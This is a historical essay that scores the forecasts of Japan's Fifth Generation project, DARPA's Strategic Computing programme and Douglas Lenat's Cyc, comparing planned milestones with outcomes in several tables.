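The planners wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, when computers of the time managed 100,000 at most. They hoped to get there by having many processors work on a problem at once. To see what counts as an inference, suppose a programmer has entered the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Answering whether Ann is Carol's grandparent takes three inferences, because the computer matches the question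 to the rule, then finds the first fact, then the second.

Under the 1981 plans, the machine would also translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, take dictation, and answer questions asked in ordinary Japanese. Roland and Shiman write in *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the American programme, that the wish for machine translation was a large part of the motive for the Japanese one.

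ICOT reached the bottom of its target speed range at about the planned time. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, by an outside evaluator, credits the parallel inference machine with 100 million inferences a second "and potential for more". ICOT finished the main work in March 1992 and closed the project a year later, after a final round of evaluation and improvement.

The applications, which in 1981 had been a reason for building the machine, did much worse, mainly because they stopped being goals. *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results* (Kurozumi, 1991) gave the objectives as new computer technologies, "especially parallel processing and inference technologies". Translation and dictation were no longer headline objectives. When ICOT completed its prototype, it presented applications as work that could now begin, announcing that the system was "ready to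 challenge new and larger knowledge processing applications".

Whether the project succeeded therefore depends on which version of its goals is used. It met the goals as described in 1991, but compared with the 1981 plans, it delivered the hardware without the abilities that the hardware was meant to support. The 1981 plans are the fairer test, because goals revised near the end of a project can be made to match what it has already achieved.

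The 1992 evaluators mostly praised the computer science. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) singled out the gains from parallelism and the use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software together. The other evaluator ranked ICOT's work "on par with the best in the world" and mentioned several interesting applications, such as legal reasoning. Both men were a friendly audience, since ICOT had asked for their opinions and Bibel was a specialist in automated reasoning. Even so, neither included translation or speech among his main points.

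Foreign commentators often described something grander than ICOT had planned. Their claims should not count against ICOT's planners, though the planners' own list was ambitious. A standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes calls the project "a 10-year plan to build intelligent computers". According to Roland and Shiman, many members of Congress feared that Japan would leap past the United States, and American computer scientists used this fear to get money from the government. American companies set up a research consortium, MCC, which later funded Cyc, an attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

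### How DARPA set its dates

DARPA published its plan on 28 October 1983. It chose three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. These would need vision, speech, language and expert systems, which would need much faster computers. DARPA hoped the demands of the applications would "pull" the rest of the research along.

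The plan gave dates for the abilities as well as the applications, by US fiscal year:

| Year | Vision | Speech | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain with crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Understand some commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Understand paragraph-length intelligence reports on one subject |
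| 1989 | | 200 words from any speaker, in severe noise | |
| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Hold a conversation while helping to plan a task |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from 10,000 words, from any speaker, in moderate noise | |
| 1993 | | | "Substantive understanding" of streams of text |

Whether these milestones were forecasts is debatable. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought research too unpredictable for a detailed schedule. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on one because Congress and the armed services wanted to know what they would get. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that DARPA set many of the targets, including those for speech, with the needs of the three applications in mind. Targets set that way are not evidence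 of what laboratories could deliver.

To set the vision milestones, Clint Kelly, who ran the applications, and Ronald Ohlander, who ran the AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly found their answers far too conservative and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strenuously. Kelly thought the final compromise was too easy, while the researchers still thought it was too hard.

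The people who were going to do the work were more cautious than the published dates suggest, which is to their credit. But the schedule still counts as DARPA's forecast, even if a manager had made it more ambitious, because DARPA published it with the statement that "we believe that the goals are achievable".

Over the whole programme, DARPA got roughly the money it had asked for, so lack of funding is not much of an excuse either. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years and more after that, and it spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, although budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 did real damage.

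### The vehicle that drove itself

DARPA wanted a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h. When it wrote its plan, a university robot that steered itself along corridors needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists the planned speeds. The vehicle was to travel on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and off-road at up to 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989.

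The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the eight-wheeled vehicle, which had a video camera and later a laser scanner. In May 1985 it followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. The rules allowed it to drive blind for up to a quarter of the way. In November 1987 it reached 20 km/h, as the schedule required, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

That August it had also made the first cross-country drive guided by its own sensors. In these and later trials it reached 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about three quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. The organisers had chosen the routes to avoid any obstacle too small for the vehicle to detect.

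After four years, the project was more or less on schedule for speed. The day after the successful demonstration of November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project, and on the panel's advice DARPA quietly dropped the milestones. It cancelled the project in April 1988.

The vehicle met its milestones without making much progress on what they were meant to measure. Martin Marietta had so many demonstrations to prepare that it used whatever would work on its own test track. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher on the panel, called the project "too much demo-driven". The Army had no plans for robot combat vehicles and showed little interest.

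Detecting the road was far harder than anyone at DARPA or Martin Marietta had expected. Low autumn sunlight glittering on pebbles in the tarmac confused the vision system, as did shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud. The first road-following program sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. Its replacement treated the ground as flat, so it failed on hills. A third version handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly to use. Time magazine reported that the vehicle mistook shadows for logs and made errors at intersections. According to the same article, the Pentagon hoped to reach 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) by the 1990s, half the speed in the original schedule.

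In 1991, a year after the target date, Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN passed 80 km/h on roads. It was a small neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving, so nobody had to specify what a road looked like. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. In Germany, a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had reached 100 km/h by 1989 with a system that tracked a few simple features, such as the edges of the autobahn. The German system did not look for obstacles, and dirt or puddles on the road could confuse it.

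The German result also shows how poorly DARPA understood what the task required. DARPA had estimated that vision at 60 km/h would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The Munich team used twelve small computers that together ran about 120 million instructions a second, so the estimate was roughly 80 to 800 times too high. The comparison is a little unfair, because a motorway is much simpler than open country, but it suggests that the estimate was mostly a guess about which method would work.

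### Speech, language and expert systems

Speech was the programme's clearest success. Roland and Shiman conclude that the speech research met or exceeded its 1983 goals, partly because faster computers arrived in time to run it. The last goal, to recognise sentences spoken by anyone using a 10,000-word vocabulary, was hard, and its numerical targets made cheating difficult.

They give the language research the same verdict, which is harder to accept. Answering database queries in English was a reasonable goal for 1986, and programs could do it. The claim of "substantive understanding" of streams of text by 1993 is plausible if it means pulling the main events out of military messages on a known subject, but no program of 1993 came close to understanding text as an analyst would. The goal is too vague to score, so a generous score isn't exactly a mistake, but it is weak evidence of DARPA's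 foresight.

In 1983, DARPA trusted expert systems more than any other technology. It called their recent progress "perhaps the most stunning" in the field, and wrote that methods for mechanising common sense and other kinds of knowledge "have solidified and are now finding wide application". Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second, in software general enough for many different jobs.

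Two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, tried to build general software that combined the main techniques of the day, such as reasoning with uncertain facts and sharing results between programs. Roland and Shiman report that nobody could get all the parts to work together. They rank expert systems and vision as the greatest disappointments, although these had been the two most promising technologies at the start.

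This hurt the other two applications. DARPA had imagined a pilot's associate that would listen to its pilot in a noisy cockpit, learn the pilot's preferences, warn of failing equipment and suggest tactics. The project produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it. The battle management system was supposed to guess the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses, explain its advice and improve itself after each engagement. The Navy got two expert systems that helped with planning and analysis, which was much less than the plan had described. Roland and Shiman still count this as a success, and for the Navy it was one. The developers had built the software next to a working headquarters, where officers could try it on real data and complain.

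### Did the hardware forecasts do better?

One might expect forecasts about hardware to be more reliable than forecasts about understanding, because engineers can add processors to a slow computer and measure how much faster it gets. If a program can't tell a shadow from a log, a faster computer will only make the same mistake sooner, and nobody in 1983 knew what computation to run instead.

The hardware goals, however, were hard. DARPA expected better circuits to speed up ordinary computers by at most 20 to 30% a year, or about sixfold in seven years. It wanted a signal-processing machine that could perform a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade. Such gains required thousands of processors to work together, and earlier attempts at this had mostly failed.

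The programme did produce machines in which very many processors worked together, such as the Connection Machine. Roland and Shiman call these perhaps its most visible success, although programmers found them very difficult to use. No computer reached the planned trillion operations a second until December 1996, when Intel's ASCI Red did. It filled a large room, whereas DARPA had wanted the computers for its vehicle to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. The vehicle never had more than a small fraction of the planned computing power. When the project ended in 1989, it was running about 100 million instructions a second, according to the National Research Council, at most a hundredth of DARPA's estimate.

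| Goal | Deadline | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hardware* | | | |
| Fifth Generation: 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | About 1992 | 100 million | Met on time, at the bottom of the range |
| DARPA: practical machines with about 1,000 processors | Early 1990s | Connection Machine and others | Met |
| DARPA: a trillion operations a second | 1990 | ASCI Red, 1996 | Late, ratio 1.9 |
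| DARPA: at least 10 billion instructions a second on the vehicle | During the project | About 100 million | Not met |
| *Perception and understanding* | | | |
| Fifth Generation: translation with 90% accuracy | About 1992 | No longer a main goal by 1991 | Not met |
| DARPA: 10,000-word speech from any speaker | 1992 | Met, according to Roland and Shiman | Met on time |
| DARPA: "substantive understanding" of text | 1993 | Depends on the reading | Cannot be scored |
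| DARPA: 80 km/h on roads | 1990 | Neural network, 1991 | Met later by other methods, ratio 1.1 |
| DARPA: 10 km/h off the road | 1989 | 5 km/h before cancellation | Not met |
| DARPA: visual reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 1992 | Vision research fell well short | Not met |
| DARPA: general-purpose expert system with 30,000 rules | By the end of the programme | Parts never worked together | Not met |
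| DARPA: pilot's associate | By the end of the programme | Some components | Not met |
| DARPA: battle management system | By the end of the programme | Two useful planning tools | Met in small part |

Two of the four hardware forecasts came true roughly on time and a third came true late, while only one of the nine other forecasts clearly came true on time. The exact proportions mean little because there were so few forecasts and the goals differed greatly in difficulty. But hardware's better record fits what happened inside each programme. ICOT delivered its machine but not the applications planned for it, and DARPA's vision research fell short despite faster computers.

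Speech recognition came out on time even though it is a form of perception. The reason may be that DARPA could specify the task almost completely. It fixed the number of words, the noise and the kind of speaker, and anybody could count the errors. Nobody could write a similar list of everything that might appear on a road. If so, whether a task has known limits matters more than whether it involves hardware or intelligence. Common sense clearly has no such limits, and DARPA's confidence in 1983 looks worst there.

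The table gives no ratios for the goals that the programmes missed, which include most of the goals that needed understanding. Its ratios are much lower than those for the founders' forecasts, but this may not mean that planners had learned to set better dates.

### Useful by-products

Defenders of both programmes say they were worth the money whether or not they met their milestones. According to Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, the Japanese project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and around 100 young engineers worked on it. Many came from Japanese computer companies and took what they learned back with them. ICOT also gave its software away. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history, a two-year follow-on project adapted ICOT's programming language to ordinary Unix computers, so people could use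 it without the special machines.

The American case is stronger. Strategic Computing helped pay for MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured, and Kahn had always considered training researchers a main purpose of the programme. Its AI research also led to DART, a program for planning military transport. Roland and Shiman report that DART "is said" to have saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI, though an agency has every reason to repeat such a figure. They conclude that the programme probably spent its money as well as any government research effort.

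Even if all of this is true, it does not make the forecasts more accurate. The 1983 plan included neither DART nor the neural network that eventually drove at 80 km/h. If a programme's best results are ones its planners did not foresee, that supports funding research but gives little reason to trust research schedules.

A better defence of the planners is that DARPA deliberately backed projects that would probably fail. Roland and Shiman mention a failure rate of perhaps 85%. An agency that works this way should miss most of its milestones. Readers who knew the rate could have lowered their expectations of the plan accordingly, but DARPA did not include it with the milestone dates.

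## Cyc: forty years of forecasts by one project

Cyc is an attempt to give a computer common sense by typing it in, one fact at a time. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist from Stanford, started it in 1984 at the American research consortium MCC and led it until his death in 2023. People remember most of AI's founders for one or two forecasts each, and the government programmes closed after about ten years. Lenat pursued the same idea for almost forty years and kept publishing new forecast dates, so his record shows how a builder responds when a deadline passes.

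Lenat's goal was general intelligence. He began *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) by asking, "Why don't our learning programs just keep on going and become generally intelligent?" He answered that programs, like people, learn at the edge of what they already know, and that existing programs knew almost nothing.

### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat came to this view by building two such programs. Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long and partly hostile history of the project, reconstructs how they worked.

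The first was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate in 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was to look for a more general version of a concept if AM found very few examples of it. AM scored each task and always did the one with the highest score, which often suggested further tasks. It rediscovered the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat helped by inspecting the results and naming the concepts he recognised.

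Then AM went back to elementary arithmetic and stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat's explanation was that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so a program with 300 heuristics could be expected to make about 300 discoveries. AM had no good way to invent more heuristics.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could invent new rules. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of the space-war game Traveller, in which players designed fleets within a budget. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured ones with many small missiles, and won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the tournament's rules. But Lenat checked its work every morning and deleted bad rules, including one that scored highly by being credited with other rules' discoveries. He attributed 60% of the 1981 victory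 to himself and 40% to EURISKO. EURISKO also ran out of ideas eventually, because its rules for inventing rules stopped producing new ones.

Lenat concluded that people avoid this problem because they know so much about so many things. A doctor who is stuck can think of an infection as an invading army and borrow an idea from warfare. Two programs were thin evidence for this plausible theory of intelligence, especially as Lenat had steered both by hand. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that his account of AM was too vague for anyone to reproduce the program. Lenat never published the code, so nobody could tell whether AM lacked knowledge of the world or just had the wrong heuristics.

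### How Cyc was meant to work

The plan had three stages. First, people would enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Lenat often compared to priming a pump. Once Cyc knew enough, it would become cheaper to let it learn mostly on its own by reading, and Lenat called this point the crossover. After it had read what people already knew, Cyc would discover new things by running its own experiments.

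Cyc has two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules and an inference engine that combines them. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls this a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. The knowledge base contains things that nobody bothers to write down. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

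One of the project's first test cases was a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader knows that Wellington was still alive at the time. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, worked out what a computer would need in order to reach the same conclusion:

1. Wellington's sadness was a reaction to Napoleon's death.
2. People react to an event only if they are aware of it.
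3. To become aware of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it.
4. Therefore Wellington outlived Napoleon.

If Cyc is also given the facts that Wellington was in Europe and that nobody can be in two places at once, it can infer that he heard the news from someone else. Explaining why the news reached him at all is harder. Wellington would probably never have heard if Napoleon's barber had died that day. So the team added rules about fame, rivalry and gossip, and then a tree of human motives to explain why people gossip.

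Cyc's practical aim was to make expert systems less brittle. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails when patients lie, so a programmer adds a list of things people lie about and has to keep updating it. Cyc would replace many such special facts with a few general ones about conversation, for example that the listener must understand the question and want to answer truthfully, and that both people must remember correctly. By negating each condition, it could work out six ways for the rule to fail.

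Lenat did all this by hand because language is ambiguous. In "The box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, while in "The pen is in the box" it is probably for writing. A program can't tell which meaning is intended without knowing how big these things are, so it needs knowledge before it can read. This is a good argument that reading takes knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person has to type the knowledge in. A program might learn to read and acquire the knowledge together from a very large amount of text. Lenat dismissed such ideas as hopes for a free lunch.

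### The plan of 1985

Lenat and his co-authors used a one-volume desk encyclopedia to estimate the size of the job. In the first phase, a small team would encode about 400 articles, each of a different kind, along with the knowledge the writers had assumed their readers had. The team stored this knowledge in frames, which are records with a slot for each property of a concept. The first article was about coke, the fuel, and its frame had slots for colour, hardness and ingredients. Lenat and his co-authors expected to have about 10,000 frames by the end of the phase.

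The second phase would run from 1988 to 1993. Between 10 and 50 people would add the rest of the 30,000 articles by copying the most similar existing entry and changing the details. Someone adding Britannia metal, for instance, would start from pewter. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the plan assumed each person would add one paragraph a day, for a total of about 150 person-years. Products would follow in the later 1990s.

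This estimate relied on the work becoming much easier. In the autumn of 1985, each new article needed dozens of new common-sense frames. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this number would fall more than two hundredfold and settle at about 0.1.

Lenat and colleagues described in advance what failure would look like, which few builders did. If the 400 articles were not within reach after a few years, it would be time to "rethink the entire project". If they were nowhere near finishing the encyclopedia after about a decade, the project would need "serious replanning". They also admitted that some of their ideas might not work at a larger scale.

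They were more confident about the state of the science. They wrongly assumed that AI had understood enough about representation and inference "for many years", and that nobody had sat down and done the work. Lenat reported that by 1995 the team had given up the simple frame language because it was awkward for ordinary sentences such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". They had also dropped numerical probabilities for most facts and added contexts, so that "You cannot see anything" could be true in the dark without being true everywhere. Lenat later counted about 150 technical obstacles, all of which he believed the team had overcome by 1990.

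The encyclopedia forecast can't be tested because the team changed the goal. They decided that Cyc needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out, a change Lenat described as moving from the black ink to the white space around it. It was probably the right decision scientifically, but it replaced a goal that outsiders could have checked by counting articles with one where nobody can measure how much work is left.

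### "September 1, 1994"

In the 1985 plan, reading was mainly a fallback in case the typists fell behind. By 1989 it was central to the plan. Lenat defined the crossover as the point when it would be "cost-effective to enlarge the system" by having it learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He expected this to happen at roughly the end of 1994. Later in the same note, he answered the question in his title with a tongue-in-cheek exact date, "September 1, 1994", because the project had started in September 1984 and the crossover "was and still is scheduled" for ten years later.

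He also gave numbers. Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994:

- 1989: 500,000
- mid-1990: 500,000 × 10 = 5 million
- end of 1994: 5 million × 10 = 50 million

The first step alone should have worried readers, because the team had taken about five years to enter half a million items and now expected to enter nine times as many in at most eighteen months.

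The second step also looks unrealistic. If 50 people, the upper end of the 1985 staffing plan, had worked for five years, each would have had to add about 200,000 entries a year to reach the required 49.5 million. Over 200 working days of eight hours, that is about 1,000 entries a day, or two a minute. In 1995 Lenat reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-made entries, which is about 50 per person per working day. The forecast therefore required people to work about twenty times faster than that, unless Cyc did most of the work, which it was only supposed to start doing once it had the 50 million entries.

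In 1990 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha published a midterm report. According to Liu, they considered the project on schedule and still expected to finish priming the pump by 1995. The report set out three levels of success, "good", "better" and "best". In the "good" outcome, the project would at least teach people whether the symbolic approach was flawed, even if nobody used Cyc. In the "better" one, other AI researchers would build their own programs on it. Lenat and Guha answered "Yes" to the "better" level, so they expected to reach at least that one. In a book from about the same time, they looked forward to a day around 2000 when nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc.

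### Counting common sense

Cyc did not reach the forecast 50 million entries by 1994 and has not reached them since. The table compares the sizes that Lenat or his team reported with the sizes they said or implied would be enough. The figures for 1989 and 1995 come from Lenat's articles, and Liu collected the others.

| Year | Reported size | Size thought to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 500,000 entries | 50 million for the crossover |
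| About 1990 | 1 million assertions | At least 100 million, since the team thought it had done 0.1% of common sense and needed 10 to 50% |
| 1991 | | 10 million facts |
| 1995 | 1 million axioms | 1 million |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million to know as much as a typical person |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | About 16 million, since Lenat called the pump 95% primed |
| 2022 | 30 million rules | |

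Cyc's entries from 1989 and its axioms from 1995 are not the same unit. Around 1990 the team lost some progress when it rewrote much of the system in a more expressive language, and one axiom from 1995 may express what took several entries in 1989. Lenat explained in 1995 why he thought exact counts were misleading. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and the team could have typed in about a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". They made a smaller and better knowledge base by entering one rule, that people in one profession are generally not in another, and a thousand short facts such as "Surgeons are doctors".

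That is a fair point, so the table doesn't establish a 98% shortfall in 1995. However, Lenat had used the same kind of count to make his forecast in 1989. The same objection would rule out using the number of entries as evidence that the project is on schedule.

The last column is more revealing because its figures vary far more than differences in units can easily explain. In 1995 Lenat wrote that the idea in the early 1980s had been to craft a million axioms by hand as a "critical mass". The 1985 article does not give that figure, and in 1989 he had wanted fifty times as many entries. But he had almost exactly one million in 1995. He may have been thinking in the new units, or adjusted his memory to fit the result.

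The number of concepts in Cyc provides a second check. In 1991 Lenat and the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum expected the finished Cyc to have about a million concepts, and several rough estimates agreed. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Minsky assumed that people learn four concepts an hour for 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21, which makes 800,000, although 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including nights. Cyc had about 100,000 concepts in 1995 and 1.5 million terms by 2017. It had passed the target but was still not learning by itself. Terms and concepts may not be quite the same thing, but this suggests that slow data entry was not the only problem.

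### New dates for an old goal

By November 1995 the crossover was about a year overdue, but Lenat did not mention the missed date. He wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point" and that his team had "very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years. Liu treats this as a forecast that Cyc would start learning on its own by 2005, though Lenat's words don't quite commit him to that. Unlike the 1989 forecast, they gave no date for the crossover, so readers could not prove him wrong.

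Lenat was bolder in *Scientific American* the same year, where he wrote that "the goal of a general artificial intelligence is in sight". In 1997 and 1998, two business magazines reported that he expected a "generally intelligent artifact" by 2020 or 2025.

Lenat was much better at predicting what people would want from such a system. In 1995 he described word processors that would notice when somebody had typed "sock" for "dock", and email programs that would flesh out a rough draft. Both features are now ordinary, but they come from software that learned from text, not from Cyc. As with the imaginary dictation company, his forecast was right about the field but wrong about his own project.

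Lenat gave his most detailed new schedule in 2001, when the internet seemed to offer a way around typing in knowledge by hand. According to Liu's account, which draws on interviews from the time, he planned to let volunteers teach Cyc online. He expected them to add 10 million assertions in 2002 alone and bring the total to 100 million by 2007, when Cyc would hold as much knowledge as a typical person. By 2011 it would contain everything that people collectively know, and would then have to do experiments to learn more. He drew a journalist a graph that showed fifteen years of slow growth followed by a sudden, steep rise.

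Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project in 1995, released part of the system as OpenCyc, but the expected crowd of contributors never came. The only crowd-sourcing effort Liu could find was an online game from 2005 in which players judged whether statements were true, and Liu found no figures for what it collected. OpenCyc had its last release in 2012, and the company withdrew it in 2017. In 2005 Lenat was more cautious, saying it could easily take another two decades before an expanded Cyc underlay countless programs.

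In 2016 Lenat considered Cyc "ready for the real world", according to *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (Metz, 2016), which reported that the system had 15 million rules. MIT Technology Review (2016), in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, described a new company, Lucid, that was developing a personal assistant with Cyc's knowledge and talking to banks. Lenat gave "the doneness of Cyc" as part of the reason for selling it more widely, and said that most of the knowledge still to be entered belonged to specialized fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

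Cyc did not meet the 1989 definition of done. The best evidence comes from Lenat himself, who explained in his last paper, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, that people still checked each axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base. Liu points out that if the team had solved the technical problems by 1990 and given Cyc enough initial knowledge by about 2016, it is hard to see what was stopping Cyc from learning. Lenat and Marcus's answer was that Cyc still could not understand ordinary language well enough, but Lenat had started the project on the theory that common-sense knowledge would make such understanding possible.

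### Tests by outsiders

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, tested Cyc in 1994 and published a report. After the team's demonstrations, he tried everyday questions he had prepared, and Cyc could not handle most of them. This was ten years into the project and within months of the planned crossover. One visitor's questions are not a fair sample of common sense, and Cyc was still growing, but no later outsider seems to have published as direct a test.

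Public benchmark results would have been better evidence. Lenat liked to cite sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where readers need common sense to tell who "they" are. Researchers later built standard tests from such sentences, which are known as Winograd schemas. Liu searched for Cyc's score on these tests or any other public benchmark but found none, and Cycorp did not reply when Liu asked.

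The team's figures on language are hard to compare. In 1994 Guha and Lenat wrote that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 the team reported that a system for translating English sentences into Cyc's language got them right about half the time. The second test is harder, since a program can parse a sentence without representing its meaning. Still, twenty-two years into the project, a system that translated about half of its sentences correctly was far from learning by reading.

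Even sympathetic experts could not judge the project. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who both favour symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that Cyc's builders had published "astonishingly little" in the first fifteen years and that no systematic evaluation had appeared. In 2016, Davis suggested that the team design its own test, because even a self-chosen task would be better than nothing.

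*U.S. News & World Report* wrote in 2003 that Cyc had predicted anthrax in the mail six months before the attacks of 2001. Cyc also generated a scenario in which 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives attacked the Hoover Dam. Without a full list of its predictions, nobody can tell whether the anthrax warning was insight or one lucky guess among many.

### Thirty million assertions

Liu sums up the whole effort as about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu gathered every figure that Lenat, Cycorp and the press had made public over the decades, so these are not three independent measurements. The 30 million appears in the title of an article that Lenat published in 2022, and the cost follows closely from the labour, at about $100,000 per person-year. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, though Lenat had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost.

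The figures allow a rough check on whether the knowledge already in Cyc made it easier to add more. By about 2002 the project had spent about $60 million and had about 1.5 million assertions, or $40 per assertion. The remaining 28.5 million cost about $140 million, or $5 each. Liu's own estimates are lower, at $5 until 2010 and $0.70 after 2015. They are hard to reconcile with the totals, but they show a similar drop.

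Liu attributes the seven- or eightfold fall in cost to easier material, which seems a more likely explanation than Cyc having begun to help teach itself. After 2015, much of the new material came from commercial projects, and it is easier to encode business rules that a customer has already written down than to work out from scratch what everybody knows about fruit. Costs in most industries also fall with practice. If Cyc had been learning mostly by itself, the cost should have fallen much further.

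### The company that survived

Most expert-system companies of the 1980s disappeared, but Cycorp stayed in business. By Lenat's account it was profitable, debt-free and almost entirely owned by its employees. In 2005 about half its revenue came from the American government. Its customers have included Goldman Sachs, which used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window".

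The hospital project is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed only 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. If so, Cyc was providing the shared foundation for expert systems that he had promised in 1985. However, these are the builder's own figures. Some anonymous former employees have written that programmers often built solutions by hand and that management overestimated how much Cyc worked out for itself. Liu reports these claims as unverified rumour, and they should be given little weight.

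Cyc's customers were buying something much narrower than a general intelligence. At the Cleveland Clinic, users had to confirm what they meant by choosing from fragments that Cyc suggested. At a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers, a speaker for Cycorp called the company "the last surviving large expert system company". That is a respectable outcome but an odd one, because Lenat had founded Cyc to escape the limits of expert systems.

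Lenat and Guha's "good" outcome of 1990, in which other people would learn from the attempt, came only half true. Cyc is by far the largest test of the idea that people can write down enough common sense to get a machine started. Its failure over four decades, despite patient funding and a committed leader, is real evidence against that idea, but the evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see why it failed. Cycorp published few details of how its inference engines performed, and between 2014 and 2016 it removed most of its public documentation from the web. A defender can still argue that the company was too small or too secretive and that a better-run project would have worked.

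### The scores

Cyc never reached the crossover. But around 2020 other people built systems that learn mostly by themselves from online texts, which was the goal in Lenat's title. One was OpenAI's GPT-3, a large neural network released in 2020, and nobody had entered common-sense rules into it first. Lenat insisted to the end that such programs only match patterns, but in their 2023 paper he and Marcus conceded that chatbots of this kind were often better than Cyc at understanding language. As with the dictation company, the outcome counts against his method more than against his goal.

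Minimum ratios run to December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985: encode a 30,000-article encyclopedia | 1993 | Team changed the goal | Not met |
| 1989: 5 million entries | Mid-1990 | 1.5 million in 2001, 15 million by 2015 | Met late, ratio above 8, if the units are comparable |
| 1989: 50 million entries | End of 1994 | 30 million in 2022 | Not met, at least 7.4 |
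| 1989: crossover to learning by reading | End of 1994 | Large language models, about 2020 | Met later by others with other methods, ratio 6.2 |
| About 1989: nobody wants a computer without Cyc | About 2000 | Few people have used it | Not met, at least 3.4 |
| 1990: "better" outcome, other researchers build on Cyc | No firm date | Very little outside use | Not met |
| 1995: "very high" hopes for language and learning | 2005 | Names no result | Cannot be scored |
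| 1997 and 1998, as reported: generally intelligent artifact | 2020 or 2025 | Cyc is not one | Not met, at least 1.0 to 1.3 |
| 2001: 100 million assertions | 2007 | 30 million in 2022 | Not met, at least 4.2 |
| 2001: Cyc knows everything people know, then experiments | 2011 | Neither happened | Not met, at least 2.5 |
| 2016: Cyc is largely done | Already true, by Lenat's account | Paying customers, but no learning by itself | True only as a commercial claim |

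## Small companies and institutes that set out to build AGI, 1996 to 2015

Cyc began with money from large American companies, but most of the people who set out to build AGI after Lenat had much less. By the mid-1990s the goal was out of fashion in universities, and the groups that still said they were building general intelligence were small companies and institutes funded by private investors, donations and consulting work. Many of their forecasts were therefore conditional on the project being funded.

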